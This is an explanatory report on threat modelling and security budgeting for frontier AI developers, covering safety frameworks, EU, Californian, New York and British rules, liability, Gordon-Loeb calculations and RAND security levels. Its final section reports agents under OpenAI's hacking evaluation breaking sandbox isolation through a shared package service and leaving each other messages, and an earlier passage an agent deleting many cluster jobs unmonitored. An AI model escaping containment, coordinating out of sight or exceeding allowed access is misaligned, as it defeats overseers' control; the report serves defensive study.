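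| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting limits on acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security against theft, safeguards against misuse, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making, audit, board oversight, transparency | 20% | 75% |

The threat descriptions in these frameworks mostly concern harm from models, and security is only one part of risk treatment, so none of the scores measures how well a company protects its weights. The researchers also graded written commitments, so a company with excellent defences and a vague framework would score badly. The benchmark is partly SaferAI's own, since it comes from an earlier paper led by one of the six researchers.

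The study's findings about wording are more useful to an outsider than its percentages. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say. When a framework leaves that much discretion, outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken a promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

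Anthropic and Meta have both rewritten their frameworks since then. Meta's new version names the responsible executives and includes a log of changes, which addresses two of the study's criticisms. According to the log, Meta changed its response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta promises to justify its changes in the log, but it gives no reason there for this one.

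### The EU's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may do soon.

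The code doesn't name states as attackers, so a developer has some room to argue that it doesn't have to plan for them. Developers must plan for insiders, and the code's measures against them also cover models that copy themselves out or sabotage work. Anthropic signed the code, but the only insiders its ASL-3 protections cover are those without access to the weights. It is up to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to decide whether that is enough.

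A signatory must send the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's approval. Before selling a model, it must also send a report explaining how its defences meet the security goal and how far they match recognised guidance. The code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example of such guidance. A signatory has to publish only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its defences or reveal sensitive business information. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the act in another way.

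### California, New York and Britain

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they prevent insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't specify which attackers developers must defend against. The requirement on model weights covers the invented developer's threats A and B (two ways of stealing weights), but not threat D (the exposure of customer data) or the theft of a training method.

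Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls Anthropic the first major developer to publish such a plan. In the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic also describes how it protects model weights. The framework is separate from the voluntary policy compared above, and both are relevant to anyone checking the company's legal promises.

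A developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It also receives reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to Anthropic's summary of the law. The state exempts both from public records requests, which removes a common worry about giving documents to a government.

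Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU code gives developers five days to make an initial report of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. If criminals copied the hypothetical developer's weights but had not yet used them, the developer might have to report the theft to the EU by that deadline but not to California.

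New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53 on what large developers must publish and may redact. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that nobody yet knows what counts as a developer violating its own framework. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the penalties may encourage the discretionary language that the study criticises.

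Britain relies on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025. The standards body ETSI has since turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should model threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, and review the results regularly. When they find a threat they can't resolve, they should tell the organisations that run the system, which should then inform the users. The American laws don't require developers to provide this information. No regulator enforces the British code, but a large customer can make compliance a condition of its contract.

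| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the full document | What the public or customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with binding law | AI Office | Summaries where necessary, without sensitive detail |
| SB 53 | In force | No one by default; the developer keeps the unredacted text for five years | The framework, with redactions explained |
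| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with a new state oversight office | Similar to SB 53 |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | No one | Operators and users learn of unresolved threats |

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act requires publication

Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest that another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, in effect requires manufacturers to publish threat models. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU must write a security risk assessment for each product, which is essentially a threat model, and include it in the product's technical documentation.

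The act doesn't give the public access to this documentation, however. The manufacturer must keep it for at least ten years and show it to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products, when they give a reason for asking. An outside body that certifies the product may see it too. Customers receive instructions, which must describe any foreseeable use or misuse that could create significant security risks. A manufacturer could meet this duty with a page of warnings, without releasing its diagrams or list of threats.

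The act lists types of product that matter especially for security, such as password managers and operating systems. Most of them may need an outside assessment, but makers of open-source products of these types can assess themselves instead if they publish the technical documentation. This is the one case in which publication is a condition, so Kohnfelder and Shostack are right about only a small group of products.

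The act's scope also limits its use for AI. It covers products that connect to a device or network, which would include a coding assistant installed on a laptop or a speaker with a built-in chatbot. It also covers the manufacturer's remote servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally a service, which the act doesn't cover. The act also excludes a developer's research cluster and medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it wouldn't help the hospital that is comparing infusion pumps.

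Threat D may therefore fall under the act if the invented developer's customers install the agent product. The thefts of weights in threats A and B would matter under the act only to the extent that they affected that product.

### A recorded threat as evidence of foreseeability

In a US civil suit, each side can usually demand internal documents that bear on the dispute, which could include the register, the board papers and old drafts of both. An entry in the register shows that the company knew about a threat. If nobody paid for a control and the attack then happened, a claimant can argue that the harm was foreseeable and that the company chose to risk it. Foreseeability matters especially when weights are stolen, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the company could have foreseen it.

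California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If OpenAI had written down before July that agents under test might attack outside systems, California could use that record to show that the company knew of the risk. OpenAI could also cite the record to show that it had considered the danger and taken reasonable precautions, provided the record lists some.

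American courts sometimes judge precautions by a rule from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which says a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. That product resembles expected annual loss, so a claimant could take it from a register that includes estimates. For threat A, the claimant could compare an expected annual loss of $40 million with three months' pay for two engineers.

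That comparison would use the wrong loss, because the court would ask about harm to other people and the $40 million covers only harm to the company. A developer that had never estimated harm to the public would have no better figure to offer and would have to explain why it had estimated only its own losses.

Regulators can demand documents without suing. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony as well. The Commission acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and it can test for deception by comparing what a company tells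 customers with what its staff have written.

The software company SolarWinds faced that comparison after Russian hackers broke into its products. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued in 2023 and quoted an internal presentation that called the company's remote access "not very secure". In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the agency pursue its claim that the security statement on SolarWinds' website had misled investors. The agency dropped the case in November 2025. The claim the judge allowed concerned the difference between the company's internal and public accounts of its security. A developer can avoid such a difference by basing both accounts on the same entry.

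### The risk of having no record

Writing nothing down may not protect a developer from legal claims, because a threat can be foreseeable even if the company never recorded it. RAND's 38 attack vectors are public, and a claimant can ask why a developer worth billions of dollars didn't check its systems against them. Some regulators punish the missing record itself. US health regulators, for example, have repeatedly penalised hospitals and clinics for failing to analyse the risks to patient data thoroughly. A developer that signed the EU code but didn't write down its security goal would be breaking its commitment even if no attack took place.

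Missing records also make it harder for a company to defend itself. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an AI agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agent's actions.

Deleting a damaging entry in a threat model is worse for a company than never having written it, because a company must preserve relevant documents once it can expect a lawsuit. If it deliberately destroys them, a court may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

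Sending documents through lawyers only partly protects them from disclosure. After a breach in 2019, the bank Capital One argued that a report by the security company Mandiant was confidential because the bank's lawyers had overseen the work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. A threat model that guides engineers and budgets has an obvious business purpose, so a developer should assume that a court will read it. Separate legal advice about the threat model has a better chance of staying confidential.

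The wording of a decision can matter as much as the decision. If the invented developer postpones two-person approval for weight exports, an entry that reads "Rejected, too expensive" would look terrible after a theft. A better entry would state that the team is first removing the service account's excessive rights, that the head of research infrastructure will check every export by hand until March, and that the chief executive accepted the remaining risk on a given date. The developer has to write this when it makes the decision. It then has to carry out the manual checks, because a broken promise in the register is also evidence against it.

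## Deciding which defences to pay for

The invented developer expects to lose $101 million in an average year to its four threats, and it has $20 million a year for new defences. Starting with the biggest threat may not be the best use of that money, because one control can reduce several threats and some large threats have no good remedy. The developer can make the choice in five steps:

1. Link each proposed control to the threats it would reduce.
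2. Estimate how far it would cut each threat and what it would cost per year.
3. Calculate what the controls would save in combination, so that two of them don't both get credit for stopping the same attack.
4. Choose the combination that saves the most within the budget.
5. Record which controls the company refused, what risk remains and who accepted it.

### Linking controls to threats

The developer has five proposals. Stronger login would tie each session to an employee's own device, so a stolen session token would not work on another device. A narrow interface would let researchers run a model but not copy its weights. Signed software builds would let the training cluster reject code that someone had altered in transit. Permission limits would stop the agent product from opening data its task doesn't require. Staff vetting would mean background checks for people with sensitive access.

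| Control | Yearly cost | Effect | Yearly saving on its own | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger login | $4 million | Cuts A (theft with staff credentials) by 60% | $24 million | $6.00 |
| Narrow interface | $10 million | Cuts A and B (an insider working for a state) by 50% each | $40 million | $4.00 |
| Signed software builds | $6 million | Cuts C (tampering through a supplier) by 60% | $9 million | $1.50 |
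| Agent permission limits | $2 million | Cuts D (exposure of customer data) by 50% | $3 million | $1.50 |
| Staff vetting | $8 million | Cuts B by 30% | $12 million | $1.50 |

The table leaves out two-person approval for weight exports, a control that needs only two engineers for three months. If a proposed control has no threat listed beside it, either the company doesn't need the control or the threat model is missing an entry.

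The yearly cost should include upkeep and lost working time as well as the purchase. For example, hardware that costs $12 million, lasts four years and needs $1 million of maintenance a year costs $4 million a year. An hour's delay on each of 2,000 exports a year, at $200 an hour, adds $400,000. Defences also age, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) treats security as an asset that steadily loses value unless the company keeps investing in it.

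The least certain numbers are usually the estimates of how much each defence reduces risk, in percentage terms. RAND found that experts agreed more about which measures belong in a secure system than about which ones contribute most to security. A developer should therefore give each estimate as a range and replace guesses with measured results when it can. New York City Cyber Command, for example, counted the account hijackings that its new login step blocked.

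### Choosing within the budget

The last three controls in the table each save $1.50 per dollar spent when considered on their own, so they tie in a ranking by value for money. Their value differs once the developer considers them together with the other controls.

When two controls reduce the same threat, the simplest assumption is that each cuts the remaining cost by the same percentage as it would cut the full cost. Stronger login leaves 40% of threat A's cost, or $16 million, and the interface halves that to $8 million. Together they save $32 million. Adding their separate savings would give $44 million, which is more than the threat's total cost of $40 million.

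The five controls can be combined in 32 ways, including buying none of them, and 25 of these cost $20 million or less. A spreadsheet can check them all. The next table shows five of the combinations.

| Package | Yearly cost | Remaining loss from A, B, C and D (in millions) | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, interface, signed builds | $20 million | $8, $20, $6, $6 | $61 million |
| Login, interface, permission limits | $16 million | $8, $20, $15, $3 | $55 million |
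| Interface, signed builds, permission limits | $18 million | $20, $20, $6, $3 | $52 million |
| Interface, vetting, permission limits | $20 million | $20, $14, $15, $3 | $49 million |
| Login, signed builds, vetting, permission limits | $20 million | $16, $28, $6, $3 | $48 million |

Login, the interface and signed builds are the best choice. Together they save $61 million, less than the $73 million total of their separate savings. The order of purchase can also matter. A manager who bought login and the interface, then chose permission limits because they were cheap, would have $4 million left, too little for signed builds, and would save only $55 million.

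The board may care more about a drop in the chance of a very large loss than about a drop in the average loss. If the controls work by making attacks less likely to succeed, the chance of at least one loss of $300 million or more in a year falls from 18% to 6%.

The multiplication assumes that each control works equally well against attackers who have got past the other. If login and the interface stopped mostly the same thieves, the combined cut could be as low as 60%, the larger of their individual cuts. Login would then add only $4 million to what the interface saves on A, which is the same as login's cost. The security team should therefore ask which attackers would defeat one control but not the other. Some controls also work only alongside others. An alert, for example, is useful only if staff have time to read it.

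The developer can also check whether the choice would change under different estimates. It put the yearly probability of B between 1% and 10%, and the same three controls come out best across that range. The estimate for C matters more, because signed builds pay for themselves only if the probability of tampering is above 3.3%, and the developer's range runs from 1% to 15%. The developer should therefore spend a little time and money on a better estimate of C before signing a contract for signed builds.

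### Recording what the developer refused

After the three purchases, the developer still expects to lose $40 million in an average year, and someone has to accept that loss. The developer also turned down two controls for different reasons, which should be recorded separately.

| Refused control | Reason | Who accepts the remaining risk | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent permission limits | They would save $3 million for $2 million, but the budget is spent. | Head of the agent product | Another $2 million in the budget |
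| Staff vetting | With the interface in place, it would save $6 million for $8 million. | Chief executive | An estimate for B above 5.3% |

Permission limits are a good investment, but the budget excludes them, so the security chief should tell the board that $22 million would be a better budget than $20 million. On these figures, vetting would be a poor investment even if money were available. If both were recorded only as "not funded", next year's team would have to repeat the analysis to learn which one to propose again.

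Vetting would break even at 5.3%. A trigger like this lets whoever updates the estimate for B see immediately whether an old decision needs review.

### What a government warning would be worth

Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a foreign service is recruiting inside AI companies, and that the true probability of B is 16%, not 4%. The expected annual loss from B is then $160 million. The developer's original choice would save $121 million, but the interface, vetting and permission limits would save $127 million for the same $20 million.

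The two packages are equally good when B's probability is 12%, which is above the top of the developer's range. Its staff would probably not have reached a figure that high by discussing the threat for longer. They needed outside information, and the agency could supply it only if it knew which estimate mattered. This gives developers a practical reason to show a government the threat model, or at least the entry for B and the 12% threshold. The agency might then be able to say whether the probability is above 12% without revealing how it knows.

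The warning would also justify a larger budget. At an estimate of 16%, all five controls would cost $30 million and save $148 million, so the last $10 million spent would save another $21 million. Even a briefing that raised the estimate only to 8% would make vetting worth adding to the original three controls, though it would not change the best use of the first $20 million.

A warning that D's probability was 35% instead of 30% would be worth much less, because the developer would still buy the same controls.

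### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

These figures cover only the developer's own losses. Suppose the theft in threat B would also cost the public $1,000 million, for instance because the thief used the model for cyberattacks. At a probability of 4%, that adds $40 million to the expected annual loss.

With the first three controls in place, vetting still costs $8 million. It saves the developer $6 million and now saves the public another $6 million, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But the developer loses $2 million a year on it, so a company that looks only at its own losses will refuse it.

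In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives an example in which a foreign state could plant hidden flaws in a model for use in a future war without hurting the developer's profits in peacetime. Nevo adds that competition further weakens the incentive to spend on security, because a company that spends heavily when its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage.

There are several ways to close the gap. The board could decide to count public harm as if it were the company's own. A government could require vetting, or pay the missing $2 million and obtain $6 million of protection for the public. Courts could make the company pay for harm afterwards, which would give the company a reason to prevent it. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to estimate how much harm breaches do to outsiders and how far the law makes companies bear it. Liability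 is a weak incentive if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, because the company can't pay more than that.

If the record of security controls the developer decided not to fund includes even a rough estimate of the harm to the public, the board can see which of those decisions are justified only if that harm is ignored.

### The 37% limit

A board may also want a quick check on the size of the whole budget. The best-known check comes from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. They found that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on additional security. For the invented developer, with an expected loss of $101 million, the limit is about $37 million.

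The model looks at one set of information. Let *v* be the probability of a breach with the present defences, *L* the loss it would cause, and *z* the additional spending. *S(z, v)* is the probability of a breach after that spending. The company chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

An AI developer should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar reduces the risk less than the one before and that no amount of money removes it completely.

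The 37% is easiest to see in one of the two formulas they studied for *S*, in which every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. If the first dollar saves *x* dollars, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is ln(*x*)/*x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This share is largest when *x* is *e* (about 2.72), which makes it 1/*e*, or about 37%.

| Saving from the first dollar | Best budget for an expected loss of $101 million |
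|---|---|
| $1 or less | Nothing |
| $1.50 | $27 million |
| $2.72 | $37 million |
| $10 | $23 million |
| $50 | $8 million |

A company shouldn't buy much security if it is very ineffective, and doesn't need much if it is very effective. The budget peaks between these extremes, so 37% is a ceiling and most companies should spend less. The invented developer could buy all five of its controls for $30 million.

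By the same logic, the most exposed assets shouldn't always get the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives the example of an imaginary manufacturer with several databases worth $100 million each. A database with a 60% chance of a breach receives $4 million, but one with an 80% chance receives only $3 million, on the assumption that money reduces risk faster where defences are weakest. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) finds cases in which it is best to spend nothing when vulnerability is very low or very high. A developer facing the most capable states could be so vulnerable that a modest budget would achieve almost nothing and only a much larger one would help.

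The limit holds when no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the limit to a wide range of formulas. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with showing that it holds in every case, but there are counterexamples.

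Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers threats that a company can eliminate entirely for a fixed sum. As spending approaches that sum, each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk. Willemson constructed a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, where the best budget comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one smoothness condition, the best budget came close to 100%.

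The invented developer's choice is a simpler exception. Signed builds cost $6 million, which is 40% of the $15 million expected loss from tampering, but are still worth buying because they save $9 million. In the model, a company can spend any amount, whereas the developer must buy the whole control or none of it.

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the limit on security spending for society is 37% of the total expected loss, including losses to outsiders. Counting the public's share of B would raise the developer's limit from $37 million to about $52 million.

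The ceiling is also only as accurate as the loss estimates used to calculate it. Moving B's probability from the bottom to the top of the developer's range raises the ceiling from $26 million to $59 million. The rule is most useful for questioning extreme proposals. If someone asks for $80 million to prevent $101 million of expected losses, the board should ask what makes the proposed controls unusual.

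### Attackers who change their route

Real attackers respond to defences by looking for another way in, which Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out. Suppose half of the thieves whom stronger login would have stopped reach the weights another way, such as through an unpatched server. Stronger login then cuts A by 30% instead of 60%, and the developer's chosen package saves $55 million instead of $61 million. It is still the best package, but its lead over the next best one has halved.

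In an attack tree, a login requirement blocks only one branch, while a narrow interface protects a step that every branch shares. When two controls seem equally good, the one nearer to the asset is usually the safer purchase.

According to RAND, its categories of attack can each be an independent path to the weights, so more spending on one does not make up for a gap in another. If a developer has excellent software defences but an unguarded data centre, attackers can still get in by physically entering the building. Before approving a package of defences, the security team should ask what a sensible attacker would try next, and lower the estimated savings if the attacker would have an easy alternative.

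Attackers' ability to adapt can also justify spending more than the Gordon-Loeb 37% rule allows. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who, like the defender, weighs costs against gains. The defender's best budget can then be as high as the full potential loss, and the 37% figure is too low for many starting levels of vulnerability. This may be partly because strong defences can deter such an attacker. Deterrence fits criminals, who can choose an easier victim, but a state that wants one particular AI model may keep trying long after a criminal would have stopped.

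Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. Callegaro and colleagues extended the Gordon-Loeb model to cover this, and in their simulations a company that raised its spending after attacks did significantly better than one with a fixed plan. Their model suits organisations that face a large number of attacks, so it is little help in planning for a theft that might happen once in 25 years. But a developer sees many failed attempts, so it could keep a small reserve for the weeks after a burst and agree in advance who may spend it. Slow projects, such as vetting or new buildings, take too long to help during a burst and belong in the ordinary budget.

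### Security levels as targets

The calculation so far shows which controls are worth their price. A developer can instead decide which attackers it must be able to stop and buy whatever that requires. RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) support this approach, since each lists measures that should stop the attacker tier of the same number.

RAND defined security levels for model weights in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a set for algorithmic insights in 2026. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

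| Level | Examples for weights | Examples of what insights need as well |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login; commercial security products | Intrusion detection |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| SL3 | An interface that resists copying; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security | Formal compartments for secret projects; screening of new staff; no personal devices for research |
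| SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers | Soundproofed and shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers | No remote work; living quarters on site |

A developer may choose different levels for the two kinds of asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims to protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at SL2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. That would spare its researchers most of the restrictions on travel and conversation. This choice would be a mistake if the company's main advantage were a training method that fits on one page.

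A developer working towards a target may buy different defences from those it would choose using the calculation. The SL3 list for weights includes an insider threat programme, so the invented developer would probably have to pay for some vetting to reach SL3, although the calculation rejected it. Paying for vetting may be the better decision, because the target is based on a judgement that the company must be able to withstand disloyal staff rather than on a 4% probability that nobody can check. A target also guards against people lowering an estimate to avoid paying for a control they don't want.

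But a company with a target still has to decide what to buy first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank the measures within a level, because the right order depends on what an organisation already has. RAND recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before spending on the next. It also stresses that the levels aren't recommendations about which attackers a company ought to stop.

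The two approaches work well together. The board can set a minimum security level to protect against losses the company has classed as unacceptable. The company can then use the calculation to decide the order in which to buy the measures for that level, and how to spend any remaining money on ordinary threats such as D.

The level can also vary between models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, estimates that the leading developers are at roughly SL3. It proposes that they first strengthen protection for the internal models that pose more risk than their public ones, such as versions without safeguards. Defences for those models should stop at least OC4, the tier that includes many foreign intelligence agencies. Protecting a few models this way would cost less than moving the whole company to SL4, and the company could learn from the trial. First it would need a complete list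 of its internal models, and the commentary warns that some may never have been evaluated for risk.

### Preparing for SL5 before deciding on it

Some defences take so long to build that a developer must start before the threat is certain. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

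The standard would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in even more isolated areas of that network, called weight enclaves, where only approved and signed code could run. A physical limit on how much data can leave would make it impractical to steal the weights over the network even if the other defences failed. Two people would have to be present at all times in the rooms that hold this equipment.

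The threat model directly affects construction, and a vague one could leave a developer with a building that protects the wrong thing. Thiergart and colleagues base their rules for buildings on ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence. A developer would apply only the parts that address the threats it prioritises. One that worries only about the theft of weights and encryption keys needs different rules from one that also worries about sabotage, models that act against their developer, or the theft of algorithmic insights. Soundproofing, for example, presumably matters much more for protecting insights, since people can reveal them in conversation but can't recite terabytes of weights.

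Hardware has a similar deadline. Chips with the necessary security features take years to develop. According to the draft, companies must approach chip makers while the design is still open, because they can't influence it later.

An expected annual loss covers only one year, so it doesn't capture the value of preparing early. Suppose that shielding a new data centre costs $30 million during construction and $200 million afterwards, and that the developer thinks there is a 25% chance it will need the shielding. Waiting has an expected cost of $50 million, so building the shielding now is cheaper. Building now also avoids a period in which the developer has a model worth protecting but no safe place to keep it.

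The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need SL3 or above for their insights within several years to consider preparing their facilities, staff screening and supplier checks now.

The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data from a skilled attacker, and whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states. If the links can't, companies would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media, and training one model across several data centres might become impossible. A developer should put off expensive commitments that depend on these answers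 and start with work that is useful either way, such as two-person rules and talks with chip makers.

Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement therefore doesn't mean that either company has agreed to pay for what it proposes.

### Whether the highest levels are worth their cost

Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. These would be data centres that the government owns and runs in partnership with companies, built after smaller pilot sites. Nevo doesn't separate the cost of the security from the cost of the data centres, which developers would partly need anyway, so the figure isn't the price of SL5 security alone.

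SL5 is far beyond an ordinary security budget. If the security alone cost $20 billion over ten years, that would be $2 billion a year, about 20 times what the invented developer expects to lose to all four threats. Eliminating a 4% yearly chance of theft would justify that spending only if a theft cost at least $50 billion. A company's own losses are unlikely to reach that figure, although harm to the public or to national security could. This supports Nevo's view that governments would have to share the cost.

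Lower levels are much cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting insights at SL1 and SL2 imposes little burden and that many developers may already have these measures. The burden at SL3 is noticeable, but the measures are similar to what defence contractors do. At SL4 and SL5, much of the burden is slower research, less contact between teams, and people not wanting to work under such rules, which all fall outside the security budget.

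Experts disagree about whether that cost is justified, partly because they disagree about what the measures achieve. Some of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. At the other extreme, some claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either group is right, SL5 is a waste of money, because it would be unnecessary in the first case and ineffective against such an operation in the second.

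They also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights can't be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impossible. The invented developer, with 25 people, would satisfy the stricter group. Supporters of limiting how fast a system can send out data said it prevents theft without disturbing legitimate work, while opponents called it ineffective and harmful.

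Professional background explains part of the disagreement. In the 2026 study, some conventional cybersecurity specialists questioned whether soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most participants from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence specialists may know about secret attacks, but they may also be used to organisations where money and speed matter less. A developer that consults only one of these groups will probably get a budget that reflects that group's background.

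Many of the experts independently stressed modern, well-run basic infrastructure, which lets a security team monitor its systems and add other measures later. The experts also agreed on investing in confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. In mid-2024, RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. Both are reasonable first investments for a developer that hasn't decided what level of security to aim for.

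*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals that ignore implementation costs lead to inertia, and recommends regularly asking staff how stricter rules would affect their work. A developer can also measure the effect by putting one research team under SL4 rules for three months, comparing its progress with its earlier pace, and counting how often the rules blocked legitimate work. One team is a small sample, and people work differently when they know someone is measuring them. Even so, the developer would have its own estimate of lost research time to enter in the cost column beside the price of the equipment.

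## Testing and revising the threat model

The hypothetical developer has committed $20 million a year to security based on its own staff's assumptions and estimates, some of which are probably wrong. It can look for errors by simulating attacks to test the assumptions, comparing the threat model with real incidents, and checking that the money went to the highest-ranked threats.

### Attacking the assumptions

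To test a threat model, the developer gives testers its list of assumptions and asks them to disprove each one. This differs from the tests companies often commission, in which testers try to break into their systems by any route they can find. The tests for the sample entry on stolen staff credentials might look like this.

| Statement in the entry | Test | Result that reopens the entry |
|---|---|---|
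| No copies of the weights exist on laptops. | Search 50 laptops chosen at random | One copy |
| The thief needs all 2 terabytes. | Compress the model and measure what the smaller copy can still do | A copy a quarter of the size that does most of the same work |
| The list of service accounts is complete. | Testers who haven't seen the list look for accounts that can read the weights | One account missing from the list |
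| Copying more than 50 gigabytes in a day sets off an alert. | Copy 60 gigabytes of harmless files from the same servers on a Sunday | Nobody responds within an hour |

Some tests should assume that a control has already failed, for instance by giving the testers a valid session token. Otherwise a strong login check can hide weak defences behind it. The team should also keep a list of flaws it has dismissed as harmless and retest them later. According to OpenAI, the flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless at first.

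Test results can replace guesses in the estimates. The developer gave threat A, the theft of weights with staff credentials, a 2% chance of success per attempt, partly because it thought a thief had only a 20% chance of copying the files out unnoticed. If testers manage that step in six tries out of ten, the chance per attempt rises to 6%. With five attempts a year, the annual chance of theft is then 27%, and the expected annual loss before any new controls rises from $40 million to about $106 million.

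Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. Even if the true success rate were 26%, ten attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so ten failures don't rule out the original estimate of 20%. The testers may also be less skilled or less patient than the adversary named in the entry.

### Comparing the document with incidents

For each incident, the team asks whether an entry in the threat model describes it, whether the listed controls would have stopped it, and how soon anyone would have noticed. If no entry describes the incident, the team missed a threat, and if an entry gives it a very low probability, that estimate needs revising.

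Developers can use public statistics as a rough check on the whole threat model. At large organisations in Britain, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. A threat model with many entries on exotic attacks and none on the developer's remote access system probably omits a common threat. The statistics can't confirm entries on state espionage, because they include only attacks that somebody discovered.

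The developer's near misses are more informative because they involve its own systems. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 followed several such near misses.

### The isolation assumption that failed at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off to show their full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach. They needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a shared internal service instead of the public internet.

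OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that the design assumed an agent without a direct internet connection could not get online. But a shared service had its own connection, which the agents used by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The agents also left each other messages on that service, so test runs that OpenAI had treated as separate were not.

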